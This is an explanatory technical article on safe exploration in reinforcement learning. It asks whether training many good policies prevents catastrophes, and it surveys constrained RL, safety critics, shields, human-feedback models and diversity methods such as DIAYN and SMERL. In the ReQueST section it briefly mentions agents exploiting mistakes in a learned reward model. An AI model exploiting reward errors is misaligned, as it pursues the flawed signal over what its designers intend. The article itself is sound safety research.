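# Can learning many good policies keep reinforcement-learning agents out of catastrophic states while they explore?

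## Why is exploration dangerous, and what does the proposal say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from rewards and penalties instead of from worked examples. The agent tries different actions and gradually favours those that lead to the most reward. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Atari games and Go, and to control robots. But an agent normally finds out that an action is bad by taking it, and some actions are too harmful to take even once. Safe exploration is the research problem of letting an agent learn without taking those actions.

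One proposal is to train a model to represent many different good policies instead of a single best one, and to have the agent draw on that variety when it explores. The proposal claims that variety both makes exploration more productive and prevents catastrophes, but evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

### A grid with a ledge

In a simple example, an agent moves across a grid of squares with a start, a goal, and a ledge along one side. The agent's state is the square it stands on, and its four actions are to move in each of the four directions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the ledge brings a very large penalty. The direct route to the goal runs beside the ledge and takes 10 steps, while a route that moves two rows away from the ledge and back takes 14. Grids like this are a standard teaching example. *An introduction to reinforcement learning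 for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) explains a series of algorithms using one where walking off a cliff gives a reward of −100 and reaching the goal gives 50.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$. When the agent follows a policy from start to end, the result is a trajectory: one run of states, actions and rewards. The return is the total reward over that trajectory,

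$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the ledge route returns −10 and the long route −14. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the trajectories that the policy could produce. If the agent never slips, the ledge route wins by 4. If it sometimes slips, the answer depends on how often, and on how bad the fall is.

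At the beginning the agent knows none of this, so it has to explore, which means acting to gather information as well as to collect reward. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy. At each step, the agent takes the action that looks best with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks at random from all the actions, including that one. With $|A|$ actions, each therefore has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 on the grid, each of the four actions has at least a 2.5% chance at every step, including the one that goes over the edge.

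That holds even for an agent that has learned the ledge route perfectly. If all ten steps start beside the drop, its chance of falling is about $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or 22%. (Random steps in other directions change the figure a little.) More learning doesn't lower this chance, because the random steps cause the falls. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) shows the effect with the same $\varepsilon$. With Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best policy regardless of how the agent is currently acting, the agent still occasionally steps off the cliff. With Expected-SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent is actually following, including its random steps, the agent soon learns to keep away from the edge. The agent falls while following the behaviour policy, which is the policy that chooses its actions and produces the data.

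### Mistakes that an agent cannot repeat

A fall in a simulator does little harm, because the program puts the agent back at the start, and after a few hundred falls the agent has learned quite accurately where the edge is. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which put safe exploration on a short list of practical safety problems, contrasts this with the real world, where a badly chosen action may destroy the agent or trap it somewhere it can't get out of. A robot helicopter that flies into the ground can't repeat the attempt hundreds of times. The paper asks how to ensure that exploratory actions don't have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring.

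That wording still allows an agent to cause harm in return for some benefit, but some harms are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei say in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that robots working around people should never injure them while exploring. Here, a catastrophic state is one that an agent must not visit even once, because it is too harmful or impossible to leave.

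Suppose an agent has probability $p$ of falling on each run. If it can start again after a fall, $n$ runs lead to $pn$ falls on average, and a long stretch of good runs can make up for the bad ones. If it can't start again, it has to survive every run, and its chance of doing so is $(1-p)^n$. At 22% a run, the ledge-walker's first fall comes, on average, on about the fourth or fifth run. Even at 1% a run, it has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred runs.

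Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build their theory on this difference. Learning theory usually scores an agent by its regret, the gap between the reward it collected and the reward that the best policy would have collected, and asks only that the average regret per step shrink to zero. An agent can pass that test while making any number of terrible mistakes, so long as they become rare enough. Plaut and colleagues replace the sum with a product. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The agent then tries to maximise

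$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t ,$$

which is its chance of getting through all $T$ steps. They compare this with the score of a mentor, a trusted person or policy that the agent can ask for help, and they want the whole gap to vanish, not the average gap per step. Most earlier guarantees, they point out, either assume that no action is irreversible or reset the agent at the start of every episode.

Another convention scores an agent only on how well it does from its current state onward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that this convention counts an agent as successful even after it enters "Hell", a state after which all actions are equivalent, because every action it takes is then optimal.

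Amodei and colleagues note that neither epsilon-greedy nor R-max, a method that treats unexplored actions optimistically, tries to avoid these dangers. Yet it often seems possible to predict which actions are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. Prior safety information is anything the agent knows about a danger before meeting it, whether from a simulator, a demonstration, a known safe policy or a model of costs. Engineers often supply it by hand. They might program the helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, which works well as long as they can list everything that might go wrong. In what DeepMind (2019) called the hardest version of the problem, the agent starts out knowing neither how its environment works nor where the unsafe states are.

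### Two senses of exploration

In a public exchange, the AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah distinguished two kinds of exploration. Across-episode exploration happens over the course of training, as the learning algorithm sends the agent to different parts of the environment in successive runs to find out where the reward is. The random steps of epsilon-greedy are an example. Within-episode exploration happens inside a single run, when the policy looks around to work out which environment it is in. If the ledge is on the left in some runs and on the right in others, a trained policy that checks for the edge before setting off is exploring within the episode. Shah's example of within-episode exploration was OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota. Its training varied the health of a monster called Roshan from game to game, and the program learned to go and check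 it.

Hubinger argued that within-episode exploration needs no separate incentive, because it helps the agent in the same episode. Across-episode exploration does need one, and that incentive can work directly against the agent's performance in the current episode. An extreme example is crashing a real car to get more data about car crashes. Hubinger therefore wanted "safe exploration" to mean improving exploration across episodes. Shah replied that in machine learning the term usually means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident, and that epsilon-greedy is unsafe by that standard because it can walk into traps. Hubinger accepted the point about usage but maintained that random exploration is safe on average wherever the environment is safe on average, which engineers can arrange, though a square beside a ledge does not meet that condition.

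Hubinger granted that the distinction between exploration within an episode and across episodes blurs when an agent keeps learning while deployed, without resets. A researcher who had worked on Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of test environments for safe exploration, expected episode boundaries to become obsolete, since people learn well without them. The distinction is still useful for the many-policies suggestion. Choosing which policy to follow on the next run is exploration across episodes, and it doesn't help an agent that is already a few steps from a catastrophic state unless something also makes the agent change course during the run.

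### The proposal at its strongest

The idea comes from several lines of work rather than a single paper. They share the premise, stated in *Trajectory First* (2025), that most reinforcement-learning methods produce one policy, when one could look for a set of policies that earn high reward in different ways. On the grid, a standard learner keeps only one of the two routes, while a distribution over policies keeps both. Such a distribution is a model from which the agent can draw a whole policy, usually one per trajectory.

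Drawing a route once and sticking to it differs from following a stochastic policy, which draws a new random action at every step. A stochastic policy that gives weight to both moving along the ledge and moving away from it will switch back and forth between the two. An agent that draws a route once will follow one route properly today and perhaps the other tomorrow.

The argument then goes like this. Exploration needs variation in behaviour. Epsilon-greedy gets its variation from random actions, and random actions include the worst ones available. But good policies already differ from one another, and the differences between them contain no stupid moves: neither route to the goal has a step off the ledge in it. So let the agent vary its behaviour by switching between good policies. If it draws policy $i$ with probability $q_i$, and that policy has a probability $p_i$ of falling, then

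$$P(\text{fall}) = \sum_i q_i \, p_i ,$$

which can't exceed the largest of the $p_i$. Any amount of variety among policies that never fall produces no falls. Meanwhile the agent sees squares along both routes, many of which a single policy with some noise would rarely reach, and if the ledge route turns bad it has another one ready.

The proposal's weak point is its assumption that the policies are good. The same sum can't be smaller than the smallest $p_i$, so drawing from a mixture only averages the policies' risks and is never safer than always following the safest one. Early in training the agent doesn't know the $p_i$, and from its own trials alone, it can't tell an untried disaster from an untried improvement. Committing to a drawn policy can even increase the risk. Amodei and colleagues warned that following one coherent exploration policy for a long stretch may do more harm than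 taking random actions. An agent moving randomly near the ledge may well move back, whereas one following a policy built on the mistaken idea that the goal lies over the edge will walk off.

The claim about exploration is better supported, with a qualification. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that one policy explores too narrowly when training runs in tens of thousands of copies of an environment at once. Using several policies widens the search, but too much exploration can lower the quality of the data or destabilise training. The paper's method limits how much the policies can differ, and it beat strong baselines on several tasks, including difficult manipulation with a robot hand. The gains were in learning speed and final performance, which don't measure whether agents avoid catastrophes.

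### Four readings of the idea

The proposal to learn many good policies and explore with them doesn't specify what would keep the agent out of catastrophic states. There are at least four candidate mechanisms, and they rely on different assumptions.

1. Reward variety in behaviour. The designer adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, so that the agent comes to prefer places where it has many acceptable ways to carry on. There are fewer of those beside a ledge, so the hope is that it keeps its distance. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* reports something similar for a related method, G-learning, which prefers paths far from the cliff early in learning. In that experiment, though, a fall cost only as much as five ordinary steps.

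2. Rotate among checked policies. The agent uses several policies, but only ones that have passed a test. The closest published match to the whole proposal, *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018), takes this line and calls a policy safe if it performs at least as well as a baseline. That is policy-level safety, a floor under expected return. The paper itself contrasts it with state-level safety, the requirement that the agent stay out of catastrophic states. A policy can clear the floor and still go over the ledge once in a thousand runs.

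3. Stay within a distribution of accepted behaviour. The agent may vary as much as it likes inside a region that someone has already marked as acceptable. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) the behaviour policy acts at random within a known set of safe states. It doesn't have to be any good at the task, only random enough to explore the set. The designers write it by hand or derive it from a dataset, and the paper acknowledges that keeping it inside the set is trivial in some environments and hard in others. The protection comes from knowing the set. Variety does the exploring.

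4. Treat disagreement as a warning. An ensemble is several models trained separately on the same problem. Where its members disagree, the agent is probably somewhere it doesn't understand, and it can hold back. A recent relative of the idea comes from Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, who enforce safety constraints jointly across a finite sample of models of how the environment behaves. If one model puts the ledge a square closer than the others do, the agent has to respect that model as well. These are models of the world and not policies, and the scheme can only help if at least one of them suspects there is a ledge.

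### What would count as success

Since the claim at issue is about catastrophes during learning, the natural measure is a count of them during learning. If $C$ is the set of catastrophic states and $s_t$ is the agent's state at step $t$ of training, the count is

$$N = \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}[s_t \in C] ,$$

where the bracketed term is 1 when the agent is in $C$ and 0 otherwise. Where the first visit would end everything, the figure to watch is the share of training runs in which $N$ is at least 1. The finished policy's record is no substitute. An epsilon-greedy learner whose designer turns $\varepsilon$ down to zero at the end may never fall again, with hundreds of falls behind it.

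Researchers already measure failures during training. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports rates of catastrophic failure, and OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) compares algorithms on how well they avoid serious mistakes while they learn. OpenAI's example was a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Failure counts need to be read alongside the return, because an agent can avoid every failure by never leaving the start square. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists few violations during training as a goal separate from high reward and from the safety of the final policy. It explains that these goals conflict because caution during training can keep the agent from discovering a better route, sometimes even a safer one, since an action may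 look dangerous only because the agent has hardly tried it.

A fair test compares the many-policy agent's count of catastrophes with that of a single-policy learner given the same data and prior safety information. An agent with less practice in the environment has fewer chances to fail. If only the many-policy agent has a safe region or a backup policy, the experiment measures the effect of that advantage. The fair comparison is demanding because prior information alone can greatly improve safety. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that uses pessimistic estimates to decide when to fall back on a prior policy taken from scarce data or an imperfect simulator, and proves that the agent stays safe throughout learning. The paper also says that methods with guarantees often struggle to scale to complex tasks, while methods that scale typically fail to keep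 the agent safe as it learns.

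## How do existing methods keep a learning agent out of catastrophic states?

Existing methods for safe exploration rely on information about danger, not on a variety of good policies, and they differ in how much of that information the designer has to supply. Some need only a signal that a failure has just happened, while others require advance knowledge of where every action leads. A many-policy agent would have to outperform these methods with the same information, or improve one of them.

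### Separating cost from reward

The obvious precaution is to add a large penalty to the reward, but this gives no guarantee. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent facing a penalty of −100 for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the designer got the scale of the penalty wrong, or if the agent's estimates extrapolate badly. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car maximizes its reward by driving recklessly.

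Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two quantities apart. A Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement-learning problem, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $d$. The learner then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

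A common approach is to let the fine vary. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car's collision rate falls to that level. Mathematicians call the fine a Lagrange multiplier. OpenAI tested such algorithms in Safety Gym, where three simulated robots move through clutter to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and incur a cost whenever they run into something. In the first results, the algorithms with a variable fine did better than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a more elaborate method that tries to respect the limit at every update, contradicting an earlier finding. The hardest environments looked too difficult for any method available at the time.

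The limit applies to an average, though, so it can still allow catastrophes. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the run. Without discounting, the expected cost is the probability of falling, and a limit of 0.01 allows one fall in every hundred runs. Discounting weakens the limit further because later falls count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall at step 500 adds only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, to the total, so a policy that is certain to fall at step 500 meets the limit.

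*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) addresses this by limiting the expected future cost after every history the agent might reach, as if the run started there. That rules out the fall at step 500, because one step earlier the expected future cost is 0.99. The paper's example is a robot entering a narrow passage near people, where a low average risk over the whole deployment is not enough. Because the limit applies to an expectation, it can still permit a small chance of disaster from each point. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a stricter requirement, that the worst cost anywhere on a trajectory stay below a threshold with probability 1. This is state-level safety, but the paper then works with an expected version of the constraint, which is equivalent in the deterministic case.

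Setting $d$ to zero would also close the gap, since costs that are never negative can average zero only if no run incurs any. But an agent can obey a limit of zero from its first step only if it already knows which actions incur costs. A variable fine rises only after collisions have happened.

Some recent theory covers the learning period. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs stays within its constraints, including those it runs only to gather information. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows bounded violations during an initial estimation phase, although its subtitle includes "zero constraint violation". Both results are a form of policy-level safety because they limit the expected cost of whole policies.

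### Vetoing and correcting actions

Other researchers check each action before the agent takes it. In 2020, Bharadhwaj and colleagues did this with a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the probability $Q_C(s,a)$ that failure will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The only safety information is a yes-or-no signal that a catastrophic failure has occurred. The method works like this:

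1. The policy proposes an action, and the critic estimates its chance of leading to failure.
2. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent rejects the action and draws another. In practice it draws 100 times and takes the action with the lowest estimate, even if none of them passes.
3. After a batch of runs, the algorithm retrains the critic. One term in the training objective pushes the estimates up for actions that the current policy would choose and down for actions already in the data. The critic therefore tends to overestimate the danger of actions the agent hasn't tried.
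4. The algorithm then updates the policy, but only by a small step, so that the new policy visits roughly the same states as the old one.

With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} ,$$

where $\chi$ is the failure rate the designer will accept, $\zeta$ is sampling error, $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates danger, $\delta$ limits the size of the policy update, and $\epsilon_C$ measures how much the new policy's actions can change the risk. The third term can be large. At $\gamma = 0.99$, dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ multiplies it by 10,000, so the bound means little unless the updates are tiny or the critic is very pessimistic.

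In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to half compared with earlier safe-exploration methods. Quite a few failures occurred even with $\chi$ set to 0, because the critic is inaccurate early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that an agent with only a failure signal has to fail a few times. Variety helps in a limited way, because redrawing can find a safer action only if the policy gives some probability to one, and the critic still has to rate it as safer.

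An earlier method corrects the proposed action instead of rejecting it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, had in mind systems such as data-centre cooling, where sensors report quantities that must stay below known limits. Before reinforcement learning begins, they train a small network to predict how an action will change such a reading over one step:

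$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a .$$

Here $\bar c(s)$ is the current reading and $g(s)$ is the network's estimate of how strongly each part of the action affects it. If the policy proposes $\mu(s)$ and the limit is $C$, a safety layer replaces the proposal with the closest action that keeps the predicted reading within the limit:

$$a^* = \mu(s) - \lambda g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g(s)^\top \mu(s) + \bar c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right).$$

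Suppose the reading is 0.8, the limit is 0.9, $g$ is 0.5 and the policy proposes 0.6. The predicted reading is 1.1. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.8$ and reduces the action to 0.2, which brings the predicted reading down to the 0.9 limit. The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay inside a boundary. Agents using the layer never crossed the boundary during reinforcement learning in any of ten repetitions of each task. Agents that relied on penalties near the boundary crossed it often, whatever margin the researchers chose. These results exclude any violations that occurred beforehand, while collecting the network's training data from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Each of those episodes ended when the agent ran out of time or broke a constraint. The method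 also suits only systems where a correction in the last step or so is enough, unlike a car that has to slow down well before a bend.

When Dalal and colleagues collected data by holding one random action for a whole episode, the network predicted more accurately, but the safety layer worked less well than when they chose a new random action at every step. The network learned more about danger from the more varied data, but collecting that data meant acting at random.

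### Learning about dangers without visiting them

A person can often recognise a dangerous situation from a description or a video. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that uses this ability to teach an agent about unsafe states before it acts.

The method starts by training a dynamics model, which predicts what each action will do, on random trajectories or on safe demonstrations by an expert. The system then uses this model to generate hypothetical trajectories. A person scores them, and a reward model learns from the scores. The system looks for trajectories on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most, trajectories with high predicted reward, trajectories with low predicted reward, and trajectories unlike any it has produced before. The high-reward ones expose mistakes in the reward model that an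 agent might exploit, and the low-reward ones show the person possible disasters. Once the person is satisfied with the reward model, the agent starts acting, using the dynamics model to plan ahead.

In a simple navigation test, with a program standing in for the person, the agent started in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during testing. Agents that learned only from their own training runs found the goal quickly and never learned about the trap. ReQueST's invented trajectories included the trap, and its crash rate fell to 0%.

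Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the approach with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying to avoid its edge, and scoring trajectories took another 10 hours. The resulting agent collected two of three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than a standard learner. Most of the remaining events were contractors' falls during data collection. When Rahtz and colleagues removed those falls from the data and retrained, the agent was about as safe as before, so the dynamics model didn't need examples of disasters.

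This is the older method closest to exploring through variety. The system seeks out varied behaviour, including terrible behaviour, but only inside a model. The variety is useful for safety because a person can say which of the imagined trajectories are dangerous.

### How early penalties make an agent timid

Heavy penalties can stop an agent from learning its task. Rahtz and colleagues gave their standard learner a penalty of −1 for falling off the edge. When they tried −5 and −10, the learner failed to converge.

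Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained agents in Island Navigation, a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water. Early in training, the first agent often fell in, and the penalties had a lasting effect on what it learned. It came to give low values to almost every action in every square, including the safe ones, and ended up stepping back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. A second agent, which also received the distance to the nearest water, gave low values only to the risky squares and learned to reach the goal.

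Designers can't usually supply that distance, so Mani and colleagues have the agent learn a substitute. After each run, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps left before a failure, or with a fixed maximum if no failure followed. A network learns to predict the probability of each number, and the agent receives these probabilities as part of its state input. The method needs no prior safety information beyond the cost signal.

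The added prediction reduced failures but did not come close to eliminating them. In a task where a simulated robot hand turns a pen and dropping it counts as a failure, CPO dropped the pen an average of 6,667 times during training, compared with 4,797 times with the added prediction. In a driving task, the same addition lowered CPO's total collision cost from 2,715 to 1,997 and raised its success rate from 9% to 47%. Mani and colleagues note that a state from which disaster is unavoidable can still look safe if the disaster is many steps away.

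In one of their comparisons, the prediction worked better when the network learned from the varied policies the agent had followed during training than when it learned only from the current one. The older policies had covered more of the environment. This is evidence that learning from varied policies improves an agent's knowledge of danger, although here that knowledge came from thousands of failures.

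### Falling back on a known policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (January 2026) takes a different starting point: the agent already has a cautious policy and needs permission to depart from it. Its algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a running total of the cost so far in each run. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of what would happen if the agent took that action and then followed the cautious policy to the end. With $c_{<t}$ for the discounted cost so far, $\hat\pi$ for the cautious policy and $d$ for the budget, the agent may take the action only if

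$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t) < d .$$

SOOPER lets the agent take an action only if the cost so far plus the estimated remaining cost stays within a budget. Otherwise a cautious policy acts. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. Ignoring discounting, the agent may take an action with an estimated remaining cost of 5, but not one with an estimate of 7. The estimate is pessimistic because SOOPER adds a penalty wherever its model of the environment is uncertain. As the agent gathers data, the uncertainty shrinks and the agent can take more actions without handing over control.

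Between runs, SOOPER looks for a better policy inside its learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends at the point where the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have gone on to earn. This encourages the agent to find routes that don't trigger the takeover. A bonus for visiting uncertain places encourages exploration and counters the timidity problem by drawing the agent towards places the cautious policy would avoid. When the researchers removed the early endings, safety costs stayed high in two tasks because the agent got no signal in the model that it was triggering the takeover.

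The safety proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the noise in the environment is Gaussian, that the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly at rates the designer knows, and that the model's error bars are reliable. The cautious policy must stay within the budget in every version of the environment that the designer considers plausible at the start. Its cost from any state must also be no higher than that of the best policy that stays within the budget. Under these assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning, where the designer chooses $\delta$.

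SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training on all five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. It also did so on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. After training, the car earned about twice the reward it earned under the cautious policy. A version that started from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of a simulator also stayed within budget.

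The race car can hit tyres and still stay within budget. Its cost depends on its kinetic energy at impact, so a gentle bump adds little, and the researchers compare average costs with the budget. The paper leaves constraints on particular states and learning without resets to future work. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that must never enter a given state and can't start again if it does.

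SOOPER could be combined with the many-policies proposal. Its safety guarantee still held with a different learning method in place of the usual one, because the guarantee depends on the check before each action. A learner that drew from many policies could use the same check. It might explore better, but the cautious policy and the cost estimate would still provide the protection.

### Certifying safe states one at a time

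*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) does give a guarantee about individual states. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, is for an agent such as a Mars rover that has a map and knows where each move will take it, but doesn't know which states are safe. Every state $s$ has an unknown safety value $g(s)$, and the agent must never enter a state where $g(s)$ is below a threshold $h$. The agent gets noisy measurements of $g$ from the states it visits.

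The agent begins in a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe. It also needs a constant $L$ that limits how quickly safety can change with distance. If $l(s')$ is a cautious lower estimate of the safety at a certified state $s'$, the agent can certify another state $s$ when

$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert \ge h .$$

With $L = 0.08$ and a lower estimate 0.2 above the threshold, the agent can judge states up to 2.5 squares away safe without having visited them. A state must also be reachable from the certified set and have a path back to it through safe states, which keeps the agent from getting trapped.

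The agent then repeatedly finds certified states that border territory that might be safe, travels to the one whose safety it is least sure about, takes measurements along the way, and updates the map. It never leaves the certified set. When its uncertainty is low enough, it stops expanding the set and looks for reward within it. Under the assumptions, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every state the agent visits during learning is safe. The experiments used $\delta = 0.05$.

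CoLSAFE-MDP is efficient because it estimates safety from a weighted average of nearby measurements, which it updates in constant time. Earlier methods used Gaussian processes, a statistical technique whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. On a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29° counted as unsafe, CoLSAFE-MDP explored in 0.79 seconds with no violations. The earlier method, SNO-MDP, took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Neither method had any violations on a randomly generated 20-by-20 grid.

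A difference of one violation is weak evidence that the new method is safer. The new method also reportedly certified 1,979 states, against 674 for the earlier method, which is puzzling because the grid has only 1,600 squares. The Mars test reused the value of $L$ from the random grid, although the guarantee depends on $L$ being right for the terrain.

The smoothness assumption matters most for a danger like the ledge. Suppose the agent's only measurement is 1 on firm ground and 0 after a fall, with the threshold halfway between. An $L$ large enough to allow for that sudden drop is so large that a safe measurement on one square can't show that the next square is safe, so the agent can never leave its starting set. The method needs a measurement that worsens before the agent reaches the danger, as a slope does.

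### The methods compared

The figures in the last column come from different tasks and count different things, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Information needed | Guarantee | Catastrophes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable fine (OpenAI) | A cost signal and a limit | None while the fine is still adjusting | Expected, since the agent learns costs by incurring them |
| Safety critic (Bharadhwaj and colleagues) | A signal that failure has occurred | Upper bound on the chance of failure after each update, with high probability | Up to 50% fewer than earlier methods, but not zero |
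| Safety layer (Dalal and colleagues) | Sensor readings with known limits, and 1,000 random episodes per task | No proof of zero violations | 0 in four tasks, not counting the random episodes |
| ReQueST (Leike and Reddy; Rahtz and colleagues) | A dynamics model and a person who can recognise danger | None | 0% crash rate in a 2D test after training; in 3D, 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than a standard learner |
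| Steps-to-failure prediction (Mani and colleagues) | A cost signal | None | 4,797 dropped pens, against 6,667 without it |
| SOOPER (*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*) | A cautious policy that meets the budget, and known limits on how fast the environment changes | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Average cost within budget in every task, which can include collisions |
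| CoLSAFE-MDP (Murali and colleagues) | Known effects of actions, a safe starting set and a known smoothness constant | Every visited state safe, with probability at least $1-\delta$ | 0 on both grids |

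## How can one model represent many good policies?

Most of the safety methods above train a single policy. An agent that explores with many policies needs a way to store them and a training objective that keeps them distinct. Training several policies on the same reward is not enough to make them differ. In *One Solution is Not All You Need*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020) used a standard algorithm to train six policies to cross an open square, and nearly all the paths followed the same straight line.

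### A hidden code that selects the policy

One neural network can represent several policies if it takes a code $z$ as an extra input. At the start of each run, the algorithm draws a code, such as a number from 1 to 10, and keeps it fixed until the run ends. The network's action probabilities, written $\pi(a|s,z)$, depend on both the state and the code, so drawing a code selects a policy.

Nothing so far stops the network from behaving the same way under every code. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, dealt with this in a method called DIAYN, after the paper's title. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from the current state which code the policy is using. The policy earns the reward

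$$r_z(s) = \log q_\phi(z|s) - \log p(z) ,$$

where $q_\phi(z|s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true code and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing that code. With ten equally likely codes, the reward is 0 when the discriminator does no better than chance, and $\log 10$, or about 2.3, when it is certain and right. A policy therefore earns more by going where the other policies don't go. The full objective is

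$$\mathcal{H}[Z] - \mathcal{H}[Z|S] + \mathcal{H}[A|S,Z] ,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy. The algorithm maximises the first term by drawing all codes equally often. The second is largest when the state reveals the code, and the third rewards each policy for acting as randomly as it can while staying recognisable.

DIAYN uses no task reward, yet simulated robots trained with it learned to run, hop and do backflips. *Harnessing Distribution Ratio Estimators for Learning Agents with Quality and Diversity* (2020) also reports hopping and walking from an ensemble trained only for diversity. But the DIAYN robots also learned to fall over, dive and land on their faces, because a fallen robot is easy to tell from a running one. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, on a grid, the best solution divides the states evenly among the policies, and each policy spends equal time in each of its states.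 If the grid includes the ground below the ledge, some policy has to go there. Their setting doesn't penalize this, because it assumes that acting in the environment has essentially no downside.

### Requiring every policy to be good

Kumar and colleagues put the task reward back. In their method, SMERL, a policy always earns the task reward, and it earns the diversity bonus only when its return is close to the best:

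$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \beta\, \mathbf{1}\big[R(\pi_z) \ge R^* - \varepsilon\big]\, r_z .$$

Here $R^*$ is the return of an ordinary agent trained beforehand, $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\varepsilon$ is how far a policy's return may fall below $R^*$. On the ledge grid, the two routes return −10 and −14. The long route qualifies for the bonus if $\varepsilon$ is 4 but not if it is 3, so a strict quality requirement can exclude the safer route.

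SMERL is meant to cope with change. After training, the researchers put obstacles in the way of simulated robots, pushed on their joints or switched off some of their motors. They ran each of five policies for one episode and kept the one with the highest return. SMERL was at least as robust as standard training with one policy or with five, although every method failed on most tasks when the changes were large.

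In one test of five policies on a running robot, policy 5 had the best return, −72, when nothing pushed on the joint. Under a moderate push, its return fell to −424, and policy 1 did best with −223. Having alternatives helped, but the agent found the best policy by running all five, including one that returned −1,239. If that run had ended in a catastrophic state, the agent could not have gone on to use policy 1.

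The supporting theory covers changes to the environment where the new best policy was already near-optimal in the original environment and follows the same trajectories in both. This includes a tree falling across one of several forest paths, but not a hidden pit on every path the agent knows.

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, turn the quality requirement into an explicit constraint. Their method looks for $n$ policies that solve

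$$\max_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^n} \; \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j\neq i} \lVert \psi^i - \psi^j \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi^i) \ge \alpha v^* \;\text{ for every } i .$$

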